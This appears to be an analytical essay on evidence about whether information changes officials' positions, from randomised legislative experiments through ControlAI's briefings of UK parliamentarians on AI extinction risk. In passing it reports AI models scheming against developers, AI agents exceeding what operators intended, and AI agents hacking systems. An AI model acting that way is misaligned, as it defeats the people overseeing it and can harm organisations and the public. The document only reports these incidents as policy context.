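A follow-up survey to the email experiment suggests the same. In December 2021, the researchers invited 7,355 state legislators to answer questions about AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports that 73% of those who replied considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern that innovators should take more seriously. The other answer offered was that the benefits were tremendous and the risks would not be too hard to deal with. Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%)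 answered similarly. The survey also found that 65% thought it better to start regulating AI straight away than to wait.

Only 129 offices, about 2%, answered the survey, and legislators who already cared about AI were probably more likely to respond. The survey also cannot show whether the earlier emails changed anyone's views. Grouping the replies by which email the office had received would leave about 21 offices per group, so only a very large difference between two groups could be distinguished from chance.

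Although both parties showed equal interest, 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans in the survey thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed its benefits. Democratic and Republican legislators might therefore both click on the story about Williams but vote on opposite sides of a bill to restrict facial recognition.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied debates over actual state bills. In 2019, Idaho considered a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, but some legislators denied that the problem existed. The Republican sponsor then emphasised transparency, meaning that people should be able to see how the software reached its conclusions. The legislature passed that version unanimously.

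The bill's content changed along with its framing, so the new framing may not fully explain the outcome. Legislators removed the provision that opponents had objected to, a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. The head of a trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, also played a central part in drafting and amending the bill. Idaho could therefore be used to support the view that interests matter more than wording.

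In Colorado, a 2021 bill against discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a bill restricting facial recognition in schools and policing won some Republican support, although it also dealt with race among other concerns. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour of the second bill, and industry opposition was much weaker, so framing was again only one of several differences between the bills.

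These cases suggest that "ethics" is too broad a category for campaigners to rely on. Transparency and privacy appealed to both parties, while talk of racial bias tended to divide them. The Williams case could support either argument. Jacobson and colleagues also think easy agreement has been ending, as lobbying has become better organised and legislators have moved from general concern to stricter rules. An ethics email that interested both parties in 2021 might get a more partisan response today.

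Schiff's dissertation found that social and ethical questions came up often in US debates about AI policy, but that the discussion was partly superficial and tended to become part of a larger concern with innovation and geopolitical competition. This is another reason not to infer too much from the attention that ethics received.

### Who responded, and what has changed since

Offices in more professional legislatures engaged more. Researchers usually measure professionalism by combining staff numbers, session length and members' pay. This result makes sense, since an office with several full-time staff is more likely to have someone free to read about an unfamiliar subject than one whose legislator has another job and is in session for a month a year. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in this, because the legislatures with the least access to information may also be the hardest to reach by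 email.

Offices in states with less experience of AI policy also engaged more. This resembles the Harvard book event, where people who knew little about the arguments changed their estimates the most, although clicking on an email is a much smaller step than changing an estimate. Legislators new to a subject may want an introduction to it, while those who have already passed a law may feel they know enough. But experience and professionalism were not randomly assigned. States that had already legislated on AI could differ from the others in many ways, and there are only 50 states to compare.

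If inexperience did make offices more responsive, the same emails would probably do worse now. In 2021 a message about AI policy was unusual, and many legislators had never used a chatbot. State legislatures have since taken up many AI bills, and an invitation to an introductory webinar now competes with messages from companies, unions and campaigners. But legislators who know that voters are worried about AI have more reason to open such a message. The experiment cannot show which change matters more.

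The experiment also did not test the argument that AI could cause human extinction. A reader can take a false arrest or competition with China seriously without believing that a machine could escape human control. The results give some support to campaigners who want to tell officials about real incidents, but they do not show whether a message about extinction would work better than one about everyday harm.

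Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with four emails: a control, the story about China, the story about Williams, and an account of how AI could lead to extinction. With about 1,825 offices per email and a response rate near 25%, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 4 percentage points between any two emails. The extinction email might get the most clicks only because it sounded strange, so they would also have to ask legislators for their positions, as researchers have done in other randomised tests.

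## Randomised tests of whether information changes officials' positions

The best evidence that information can change officials' positions comes from experiments on ordinary government business, such as veterans' benefits and tax letters, rather than on AI. These experiments have an advantage over the AI email experiment because the researchers measured more than clicks. Some checked which officials' names later appeared on bills, and one team asked more than a year later what towns were doing.

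### Sixteen veterans' bills

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes an experiment in the lower house of an unnamed southern US state. In 2015 Zelizer, then a doctoral student, worked there as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus, an informal bipartisan group of legislators. The experiment covered sixteen bills about veterans. For each of 76 legislators, Zelizer picked four of the bills at random and asked for a meeting to explain them, and all 76 agreed.

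A legislator who heard about four bills was in the control group for the other twelve, so it did not matter that some legislators sign many bills and others hardly any. The design produced 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without one.

Meetings lasted about 15 minutes, with one-page reports as a guide. One report covered a state scholarship that ran out once a student had taken 120 credit hours. Officer-training courses counted towards the limit, so students preparing for a military career could lose two semesters of funding. The report explained the rule and a proposed exemption, which it said would cost more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups wanted, and told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

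The main outcome was cosponsorship, publicly adding one's name to a colleague's bill. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had discussed with Zelizer, compared with 8.1% of those they had not. Zelizer describes this difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6) as an increase of over 60%.

In an interview for the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, Zelizer said that talking to 20 legislators persuaded one of them to cosponsor a bill. That rate is for a single bill, but each meeting covered four, so the meetings produced about 304 × 0.054 ≈ 16 extra cosponsorships in total, or one for every five meetings. A campaigner promoting only one bill should expect the lower rate of one cosponsor for every 20 legislators.

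### What the briefings changed

Evidence from one badly drafted bill suggests that legislators did not sign bills out of goodwill towards a friendly intern who had taken an interest in them. The bill contained an error serious enough to provoke powerful interest groups, and the briefings covered it critically. Among legislators who had no briefing on this bill, 78% cosponsored it and 93% voted for it. Among those who had one, the shares were 16 and 17 percentage points lower, whereas goodwill should have raised them.

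Only about 21 legislators heard the criticism, and Zelizer singled out the bill after the experiment, so this result is tentative. The sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some legislators may have judged the bill on a flaw it no longer had.

Zelizer's briefings might also have changed behaviour just by telling legislators that the bills existed. In that case they should have had little effect on bills that reached the floor, where everyone hears about them. The estimated effect was 5.8 points for those bills and 5.2 for the rest, which Zelizer takes as evidence that the content mattered. But only six bills reached the floor, and the reported p-value of 0.88 implies a standard error of about 4 points on the difference, so the comparison could easily have missed a large gap.

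The briefings worked mainly on legislators who already tended to support the same sponsor's bills. Among legislators with an average record of supporting the sponsor, nearly 11% of those briefed cosponsored a bill, compared with about 5% of those not briefed. The briefings made little difference to legislators who rarely supported the sponsor. Zelizer concludes that the information increased polarisation because it helped legislators act on inclinations they already had.

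Group discussion had a different effect in another of Zelizer's experiments, in which a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. Support for those bills rose, especially among members of the party that had not sponsored them. Zelizer is unsure why, but hearing colleagues talk through a bill may reassure legislators who would otherwise distrust the other party's bills.

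Veterans' policy was a good subject for detecting an effect, because legislators had few other sources of information about it. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. The legislature had also abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs, and afterwards the median House member cosponsored 4.7% of veterans' bills, down from 12.5%.

### From one legislator to the next

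Most legislators in this state shared an office suite with a colleague, and their assistants sat together in a common room. Zelizer could therefore test whether the influence of briefings spread. If a legislator had no briefing on a bill but their officemate did, any extra support for the bill must have come from contact between the two offices.

Zelizer repeated the briefings in 2016 and combined the results from both years in *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, an article on how legislators take cues from one another. In the Niskanen Center interview, Zelizer said the indirect effect was about 60% of the direct one, so for every five legislators persuaded by a briefing, about three more followed a colleague. The figure in the dissertation was nearly 80%.

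The results from the second year alone are much less clear. Zelizer (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"*, gives an adjusted effect of 4.4 points (standard error 3.7) for a staff briefing and 6.4 points (standard error 3.0) for having a briefed officemate. The larger estimate for officemates is more likely due to chance than to hearing about a bill second-hand working better than the briefing itself.

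Evidence from the US Congress also suggests that legislators follow informed colleagues. The political scientist Christian Fong said on the same Niskanen Center programme that when a member joins a committee mid-session, colleagues who often cosponsor that member's bills go on to vote with the new committee member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. The committee seats were not assigned at random, but mid-session appointments avoid the upheaval that follows an election.

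If cues spread like this, a campaigner can influence legislators they never meet. But Zelizer warns that cues may spread much less on contested or prominent issues, where legislators already have better information.

### The same facts from an advocate

In 2016 some legislators, chosen at random, heard about the veterans' bills from a citizen advocate instead of the caucus staffer. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature and still attended its meetings. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) compares the two messengers, who both gave the same information in person.

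| | Bills cosponsored | Effect after adjustment | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 16.3% | – | – |
| Citizen advocate | 13.5% | −1.2 points | 2.1 |
| Caucus staffer | 26.7% | +4.0 points | 3.1 |

Two popular bills happened to come up unusually often in the staffer's briefings, and adjusting for this removes most of the staffer's large lead in the first column. Camp and colleagues still conclude that the information was influential when it came from the staffer, and suggest that nonpartisan staff are more credible than outside advocates.

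The experiment does not establish this, though it is a reasonable guess. The adjusted gap between the messengers is 5.2 points. If the two estimates are roughly independent, the gap's standard error is √(2.1² + 3.1²) ≈ 3.7 points, which gives a range of about −2 to 13 points. Zelizer's 2015 result is better evidence that a staffer can persuade, but no advocate took part in that experiment.

Camp and colleagues also ran three experiments in a well-staffed northern legislature, where lobbyists for colleges asked legislators to tweet their support for education funding. In 2016 a college's lobbyist emailed a one-page research report on one of two budget items. Legislators tweeted support in 1.4% of cases with the report and 2.9% without it. In 2017 the lobbyist also sent the report by post, and the figures were 2.4% with the report and 3.4% without it. In 2018 the president of a trade association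 emailed 96 legislators, but nobody in that group or the control group tweeted.

These results are discouraging for campaigners who email fact sheets, but they are a narrow test of lobbying. In 2016 and 2017 the control group also got an email asking for a tweet, so the experiments measured only the effect of adding the report. Few legislators tweeted in any group, which made differences hard to detect. Camp and colleagues give the 2018 result a standard error of zero, but no tweets from 96 legislators is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

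Camp and colleagues give a more general reason to expect small effects, called the piranha problem. Party leaders, donors, constituents, journalists and lobbyists all try to influence the same vote, and they cannot all have large and independent effects on it, so most appeals must fail most of the time. The setting may also matter. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by talking to them in the capitol building.

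### Brazilian mayors and tax letters

Changing officials' positions does not always change policy. The scholarship bill appealed to supporters of both education and the military but failed, probably because of its cost. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether information changed what governments did.

At a convention for Brazilian mayors in 2016, researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor showed a sample letter and presented trials in which such letters had increased payment. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the mayors and their tax officials to ask whether the town used reminders.

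Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they were younger and better educated than the rest. Comparing them with everyone else would have confused the effect of the session with the kind of mayor who goes to one. Hjort and colleagues instead compared all the invited mayors with all the others, then scaled up the difference:

effect of attending = difference in use of reminders / difference in attendance

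The reported effect for towns whose mayors attended is 10.3 percentage points, which implies a gap of roughly 4 points between the invited and uninvited groups. About 32% of towns in the control group used reminders. The 10.3-point estimate assumes that the invitation had no effect on mayors who stayed away, although some of them may have read a summary that the researchers emailed later.

The standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Other findings support it. The estimate was almost the same whether mayors or tax officials answered, and an unrelated policy, electronic procurement, did not change. In towns whose mayor had attended, beliefs about how well the letters worked were closer to the research. Still, mayors might have responded just as well to a plain recommendation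 with no research behind it.

In a separate experiment that measured only beliefs, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, to predict how much an early-childhood programme would improve test scores, then showed them the result of a real study. On average, officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the study's result. An official who expected a gain of 12 points and read about a gain of 6 would typically end up near 10. About a quarter did not change their estimates. The officials gave no extra weight to results that confirmed what they already thought.

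### Evidence that contradicts a politician's views

Danish councillors did much worse at interpreting evidence when it touched on a political dispute. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, gave 954 of them invented figures on two providers of a public service and asked which performed better. In one version, 47 parents were satisfied with one school and 9 were not, while 107 were satisfied with another and 32 were not. The first school has the higher satisfaction rate (84% against 77%), although the second has more satisfied parents.

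When the providers had neutral names such as "School A", about three quarters of councillors chose correctly, whatever their politics. Baekgaard and colleagues then labelled the providers "public" and "private", a distinction that Danish local politicians have long argued over. Councillors were right 84 to 98% of the time when the figures favoured their side, but those whose views were most at odds with the figures were right only 38 to 61% of the time. The pattern was statistically clear in three of the four tests. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, meaning that people interpret information to fit a conclusion they already favour.

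Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to reduce the bias. In a further test, councillors saw one, three or five rows of figures that all favoured the same provider. The regression estimates can be turned into the share who would choose correctly. For the strongest supporters of public provision, looking at five rows that favoured a private provider, the calculation is:

x = 1.23 − 1.25 + 1.27 − 1.56 = −0.31

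share correct = 1 / (1 + e^0.31) ≈ 42%

| Better provider | Councillor strongly favours | Correct with one row | Correct with five rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Private provision | 77% | 92% |
| Private | Public provision | 50% | 42% |
| Public | Public provision | 85% | 93% |
| Public | Private provision | 46% | 36% |

Extra rows of evidence helped only the councillors who already agreed with what it showed. The resulting increase in the gap between the two groups was statistically significant only when the private provider was better, so it is too early to say that more evidence backfires. Danish citizens showed a similar bias. A later study, *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, found that politicians resisted attempts to reduce this bias more than the public did.

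Nathan Lee's *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022), a survey of US state and local policymakers, reached a more hopeful conclusion. Lee showed them expert findings on needle exchanges, bans on genetically modified crops and rent control. Findings in favour of needle exchanges would generally be less welcome to Republicans, and findings against rent control less welcome to Democrats. Policymakers nevertheless moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party. However, agreeing with an expert in a survey has no political consequences for a politician.

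The results may differ because the officials had different tasks. Lee's respondents read what experts had concluded, while the Danish councillors had to work out the answer from a table with a tempting wrong answer, which left more room for their politics to interfere. Baekgaard and colleagues also measured whether councillors read the figures correctly, not whether they changed their minds about public services. Two members of the Danish team, Dahlmann and Petersen, write in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that they expect evidence to have little short-term effect but think it eventually shifts political attitudes.

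### How far the conditions hold for AI risk

Information had its clearest effects when it concerned a specific proposal. The legislators in Zelizer's study could sign a bill, and the mayors could send a letter. The claim that AI might kill everyone gives officials no comparable action to take, but they could sign a bill requiring AI developers to report serious incidents. A one-page summary could explain that bill as easily as a scholarship rule. As with any public stance, signing it would not prove that an official believes AI could cause human extinction.

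Low prior knowledge probably increased the effect of the information in the veterans' experiment, and many officials still know little about AI, as García Martínez found among British parliamentarians. But AI now attracts plenty of lobbying, unlike veterans' policy, so one more briefing is likely to have less effect.

A trusted intermediary is harder to find. Zelizer worked for a legislative caucus, and the mayors' session was at a convention run by their own national association. Most people who brief officials on extinction risk work for groups that want a particular outcome, so they are more like the citizen advocate. A legislature's own research staff would be a closer match, if they were willing to present the argument.

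The evidence on AI risk is also weaker. Hjort and colleagues could cite several trials of reminder letters, and the officials they studied gave more weight to larger studies. Nobody can run a trial of human extinction. Campaigners can show officials documented incidents and tests of current systems, but predicting a future catastrophe from those depends on disputed arguments. Once AI safety becomes a party issue, motivated reasoning is easy, because officials can accept or reject those arguments to suit their party.

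Reminder letters were also cheap, and a mayor could adopt them without a legislature's approval. Strict limits on AI development would be expensive and would face rich opponents, and no single state legislator could impose them. If briefings on an AI bill worked as well as Zelizer's did, briefing every member of a 99-seat house would add about five cosponsors.

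## ControlAI's briefings of UK parliamentarians

ControlAI, the campaign group that García Martínez works for, reports that about half of the uncommitted politicians it met went on to sign a statement that mentions extinction. Zelizer's meetings about veterans' bills persuaded about one legislator in 20 to cosponsor a given bill, but the two figures are not comparable because Zelizer had a control group and ControlAI does not. However, ControlAI presented the extinction argument itself to legislators, which none of the randomised tests did.

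### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians systematically in November 2024, with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez at first looked for members with an interest in AI, found this slow, and switched to emailing widely, often following up several times with people who did not reply. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that this had led to more than 150 meetings by February 2026. Of these, 140 were introductory briefings, and parliamentarians attended 126 of those in person instead of sending staff. About 42% of the sample were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

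A briefing takes about 45 minutes. García Martínez starts by showing parliamentarians a list of signatories of a 2023 statement on extinction risk, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies. Some remark on the names ("Oh, there's even Bill Gates"). García Martínez avoids opening with the claim that AI could kill everyone, because a policy adviser at a campaign group has little authority to make it. García Martínez then explains the risk with lines such as "AI is grown, not built", meaning that developers train AI systems on data rather than programming their abilities line by line. García Martínez also brings research on AI models that scheme against their developers, press cuttings, and a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. The briefing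 ends with requests for a signature and for the name of a colleague who might be interested.

The briefings therefore include one-liners, but mainly to give parliamentarians something to repeat afterwards. Before signing, parliamentarians have also seen expert names, experiments and a poll, had their questions answered, and heard a direct request in person, so it is impossible to tell from a signature which of these mattered.

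García Martínez puts little trust in compliments, since parliamentarians are polite and will not call a meeting a waste of time. ControlAI counts actions instead, such as signing the statement or introducing a colleague.

### What a signatory agrees to

The statement has four sentences in three short paragraphs.

| Sentence | What a signatory accepts |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | That these people said so |
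| Specialised AI, for example in science and medicine, helps growth, innovation and public services | That some AI is useful |
| "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security" | That superintelligence would be dangerous if anyone built it |
| The UK can gain the benefits and reduce the risks by keeping "its promise to introduce binding regulation" on the most powerful systems | That the government should legislate |

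"Extinction" appears only in the first sentence of ControlAI's statement, which echoes the 2023 statement and reports what other people have said. That sentence would be true even if AI were harmless, so a politician who put the risk at zero could honestly sign it. Few people with that view would want their name on ControlAI's statement, so a signature is some evidence of concern, but it does not prove that the signer believes AI could cause extinction.

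The sentence about security is the strongest claim that signatories make in their own voice, and it uses "would", which is stronger than "could". But someone could agree with it because they fear a hostile state with superintelligence, and still doubt that a machine could escape everyone's control. The sentence also gives no date or probability.

The statement's final sentence refers to a promise in Labour's 2024 manifesto. Labour members could therefore sign without departing from party policy, and opposition members could sign to point out that the government had not kept the promise. The statement does not ask for a ban on superintelligence.

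Supporters of the campaign can have mixed motives. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer and one of its leading supporters, warned of an existential threat to humanity in an interview with Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, but she also complained that Britain was falling behind in AI development. For her, success would include serious investment in the UK's own AI as well as guardrails on superintelligence.

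Staff and MPs who saw an early version of the statement told ControlAI that "Nobody will add their name" to a text containing the word "extinction". They were wrong. Practitioners in Broockman and colleagues' study were similarly bad at predicting which messages persuade. García Martínez concludes that campaigners should ask how many people their feedback comes from before they give up a message they care about. That is fair, but the signatures don't show that the word helped, because ControlAI did not test a version without it. Such a version might have attracted fewer signatures or more.

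### How many signed, and after what

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster (split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords) and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to an evaluation of the campaign that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. They report that the signatories "came from 160+ meetings", and that about 48.5% of politicians who had not previously supported the campaign signed after a meeting.

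If all 160 meetings had been with uncommitted politicians, a rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures, so the other 47 or so must have come some other way. According to the post, the 48.5% leaves out people who signed by email or before their meeting began, so perhaps more than a third of the signatories did not need a briefing to persuade them. ControlAI's supporters had also sent more than 10,000 emails to UK politicians, but these produced only 5 to 10 signatures, by the post's account.

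The post also says that ControlAI had reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. For 125 people to be 8.9% of the total, there would have to be about 1,400 parliamentarians. In early May 2026 the Commons had 650 seats, the Scottish Parliament 129, the Northern Ireland Assembly 90 and the Welsh Senedd 60. The Lords has no fixed size, but had roughly 800 members:

650 + 800 + 129 + 90 + 60 = 1,729

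125 / 1,729 ≈ 7.2%

The share would still be 7.4% with 750 peers and 7.0% with 850. The 8.9% figure would be correct only if the Lords had about 475 members. The evaluation may have divided all 125 signatories by the membership of the two Westminster houses, even though 32 of them sat in devolved legislatures. By this count, the signatories included about 7% of MPs, 6% of peers and 11% of devolved politicians. Scotland and Wales held elections two days later, so some of the 32 probably left office almost immediately.

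### Spread among colleagues

García Martínez divides the campaign's growth into phases. The first few signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters took a bigger risk and nobody could point to colleagues who had already signed. From about 10 supporters to 40 or 50, the number rose steadily as ControlAI held more briefings. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues to the campaign, meetings became easier to arrange, and interest "spread from parliamentarian to parliamentarian".

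The published totals partly support this. In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the 70 or so parliamentarians briefed had signed, or about 25 people. A year later there were 125 signatories from about 160 meetings. That is about 100 more signatures from about 90 more meetings, so signatures had clearly become easier to collect.

But growth seems to have slowed after December 2025. The campaign had passed 100 signatories by then, having added about 11 a month since May. Over the next five months it added about 5 a month. At the end of July 2026, Ahmed put the total at "more than 125", which suggests little further growth, unless the figure was out of date. ControlAI may have run short of sympathetic politicians or moved its effort to the bill it was preparing.

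Influence between colleagues, which Zelizer also found, is a plausible reason for the faster growth in 2025. But supporters who worry about AI will tend to introduce colleagues with similar worries, who might have signed anyway, and ControlAI's record does not show how many were persuaded by a colleague. The briefings also probably improved with practice, and constituents were sending more emails, both of which could have contributed to the growth.

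If parliamentarians influenced one another, they may have changed what their colleagues felt safe saying more than what they believed. The fiftieth MP to sign a statement about extinction is much less likely to look eccentric than the first. Some of the later signatories could have been privately worried for years.

### Advice to other campaigners

García Martínez recommends giving every party the same message, partly because politicians compare notes and will notice if it changes. A politician's party affected the meetings less than expected. Conversations depended more on whether the politician had a background in computer science or a child who worked in technology. García Martínez also values competence over confidence and advises campaigners to say when a question is outside their expertise.

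One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now brings up possible next steps earlier in meetings. This fits the randomised tests, in which information about specific proposals worked best.

García Martínez advises campaigners to follow up relentlessly but kindly, and says that nobody has been angry about this and some people have been grateful. However, a politician who finds the emails annoying can delete them without the campaigner knowing. García Martínez also recommends leaving time for small talk in meetings. At one meeting, an MP offered to fetch coffees despite a long queue. García Martínez declined, worried about the time, but a colleague accepted and later explained that people who rush through their talking points look as if they only want to sell something.

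All of this comes from the experience of one successful campaign. Other groups may have failed despite being just as honest, persistent and patient, and they would be less likely to write about it.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

In their evaluation, lgonza and a co-author rank ControlAI's campaign among the fastest and most efficient advocacy campaigns they found in recent British political history. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on a draft. The two writers disclose all this and invite criticism, but they also recommend giving ControlAI more money, so the figures are worth checking independently.

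Five of the eight comparison campaigns collected support from national politicians in a roughly similar way. The monthly rates below are calculated from the totals and periods in the post.

| Campaign | Politicians who signed or joined | Period | Per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246, including 192 MPs | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 2.9 |
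| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 1.4 | – |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 | 0.7 |

ControlAI gained supporters quickly compared with other campaigns when all parliamentarians are counted equally, but among MPs alone it was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the People's Pledge. Its start date is also uncertain. The post counts from December 2024, but García Martínez says the first briefings, which included a request to support the statement, took place in September. Counting from September would cut ControlAI's overall rate to about 6 supporters a month.

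The claim that ControlAI used fewer resources than any comparable campaign is also doubtful. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament for 16 months and gained around 2.6 signatures per person per month. According to the post, Zero Hour had one or two parliamentary staff, which works out at a rate of between 1.9 and 3.7.

The other three campaigns are harder to compare with ControlAI's. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts members of parliamentary groups that it supports. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, about 6.8% of the total. ControlAI's corrected figure of 7.2% is about the same, but ControlAI took eight times as long to reach it. The post uses the uncorrected figure of 8.9% and presents it as slightly better than the Palestine Solidarity Campaign's.

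In ControlAI's favour, its subject was much less familiar than climate change or the European Union, which had been major political issues for years. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on AI extinction risk. But this novelty may also have made signatures easier to get, because parties had not yet settled their positions on superintelligence and a backbencher could sign without defying a whip.

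Support can also fall quickly. The Conservative Environment Network shrank from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's support should fall less sharply because it comes from several parties and includes many peers, who do not face election.

### Would they have signed anyway?

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), says the campaign began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers. If so, fewer than one in ten accepted a meeting. Those who did were probably already more worried, so the 48.5% rate would not apply to the rest.

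ControlAI may have helped to bring about the Lords debate of 8 January 2026, but it can't have created the concern of one peer who spoke in it. The peer urged the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, and to seek an international agreement to prohibit it. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), the peer also said they had had "a lifelong interest in this area" since reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*, and had first spoken on the subject as a hereditary peer in their twenties.

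Other campaigners were also active. The MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI and the author of a book on superintelligence for help in preparing (Parallel Parliament, 2025). García Martínez also names two outside causes: AI-related harms such as sexualised deepfakes had become harder to ignore, and the speed of AI development was making the subject feel more immediate.

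The obvious experiment, inviting a random half of parliamentarians to a briefing, would have trouble detecting an effect if only one in ten accepted. Suppose a briefing made attendees 15 percentage points more likely to raise superintelligence in Parliament. Averaged across everyone invited, the gain would be only about 1.5 points. With some 850 people in each group, about 5% of whom would raise the subject anyway, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.1 points, so chance could easily explain a gain of that size.

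It would be better to randomise after people accept. Suppose that 160 parliamentarians agree to a meeting, and a lottery gives 80 of them one now and 80 one in six months. Both groups are then equally curious about AI. If 25% of the first group raise superintelligence before the six months are up, compared with 10% of those still waiting, the calculation is:

SE = √[ (0.25 × 0.75)/80 + (0.10 × 0.90)/80 ] ≈ 0.059

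The estimated effect would be 15 points, with a range of about 3 to 27. Some parliamentarians still waiting for a briefing would hear the argument from colleagues, which would make the briefings look less effective than they were. ControlAI could also include the sentence about extinction in only half the copies of its statement. With 80 people per version, though, it could reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more in the share who sign.

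### From signatures to a bill

Some supporters have done more than sign publicly. Westminster Brief records that in May 2026 an MP asked the government about warnings from scientists, industry figures and Nobel laureates that AI could pose existential risks. The MP made the same appeal to authority as ControlAI's first sentence. The minister replied that regulations already applied to AI at the point of use, and mentioned new powers over chatbots. Neither point would satisfy somebody worried about superintelligence.

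The campaign's first legislative proposal was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, drafted it with ControlAI's input, and a cross-party group tabled it on 18 March 2026. The amendment would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, meaning a reasonable likelihood of serious harm to infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. It would also require a report on possible causes of such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests the amendment could create the first legal definition of superintelligence.

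Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored the amendment. They could have supported it without believing in extinction risk, since a shutdown power could also be useful against a large cyberattack. The House had not considered the amendment by early May 2026, although the evaluation calls its tabling the first time that Parliament "has considered" binding powers of this kind.

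On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a much more ambitious proposal, a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK. ControlAI had drafted it and published the text as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would create criminal offences with possible prison sentences, restrict work that could lead to superintelligence, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Sobel told MPs that "we need to take back control", using the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union, and described superintelligence as a rogue power inside Britain's data centres. He emphasised sovereignty and national security, which may appeal to MPs who would find talk of extinction far-fetched.

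Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and seek an international agreement through the UK's 2027 G20 presidency. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter is stronger evidence of commitment than the original statement because it asks for a specific ban. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

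The bill has little chance of becoming law without government support. Private members' bills rarely do, and Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short speech but no guarantee of further time. Parliament set the bill's second reading for 13 November 2026. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate scheduled for 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, so the bill probably got no real debate on 13 November. Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP who secured the 19 November debate, cited AI agents that had hacked companies and government systems, and an engineer who had left Anthropic with a warning.

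### What else reached ministers

The bill arrived during an unusually eventful few months. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after the Hugging Face break-in (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 7 September, the day before Sobel's speech, Narayan told Parliament about several cases over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). The incidents could explain much of the support for the letter to Burnham, but ControlAI's existing network of supporters may have helped the letter gain 70 signatures within days.

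Ministers did not settle on a clear position. Narayan (2026) told another committee on 23 September that the full range of interventions was still under consideration. A week later the minister called for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

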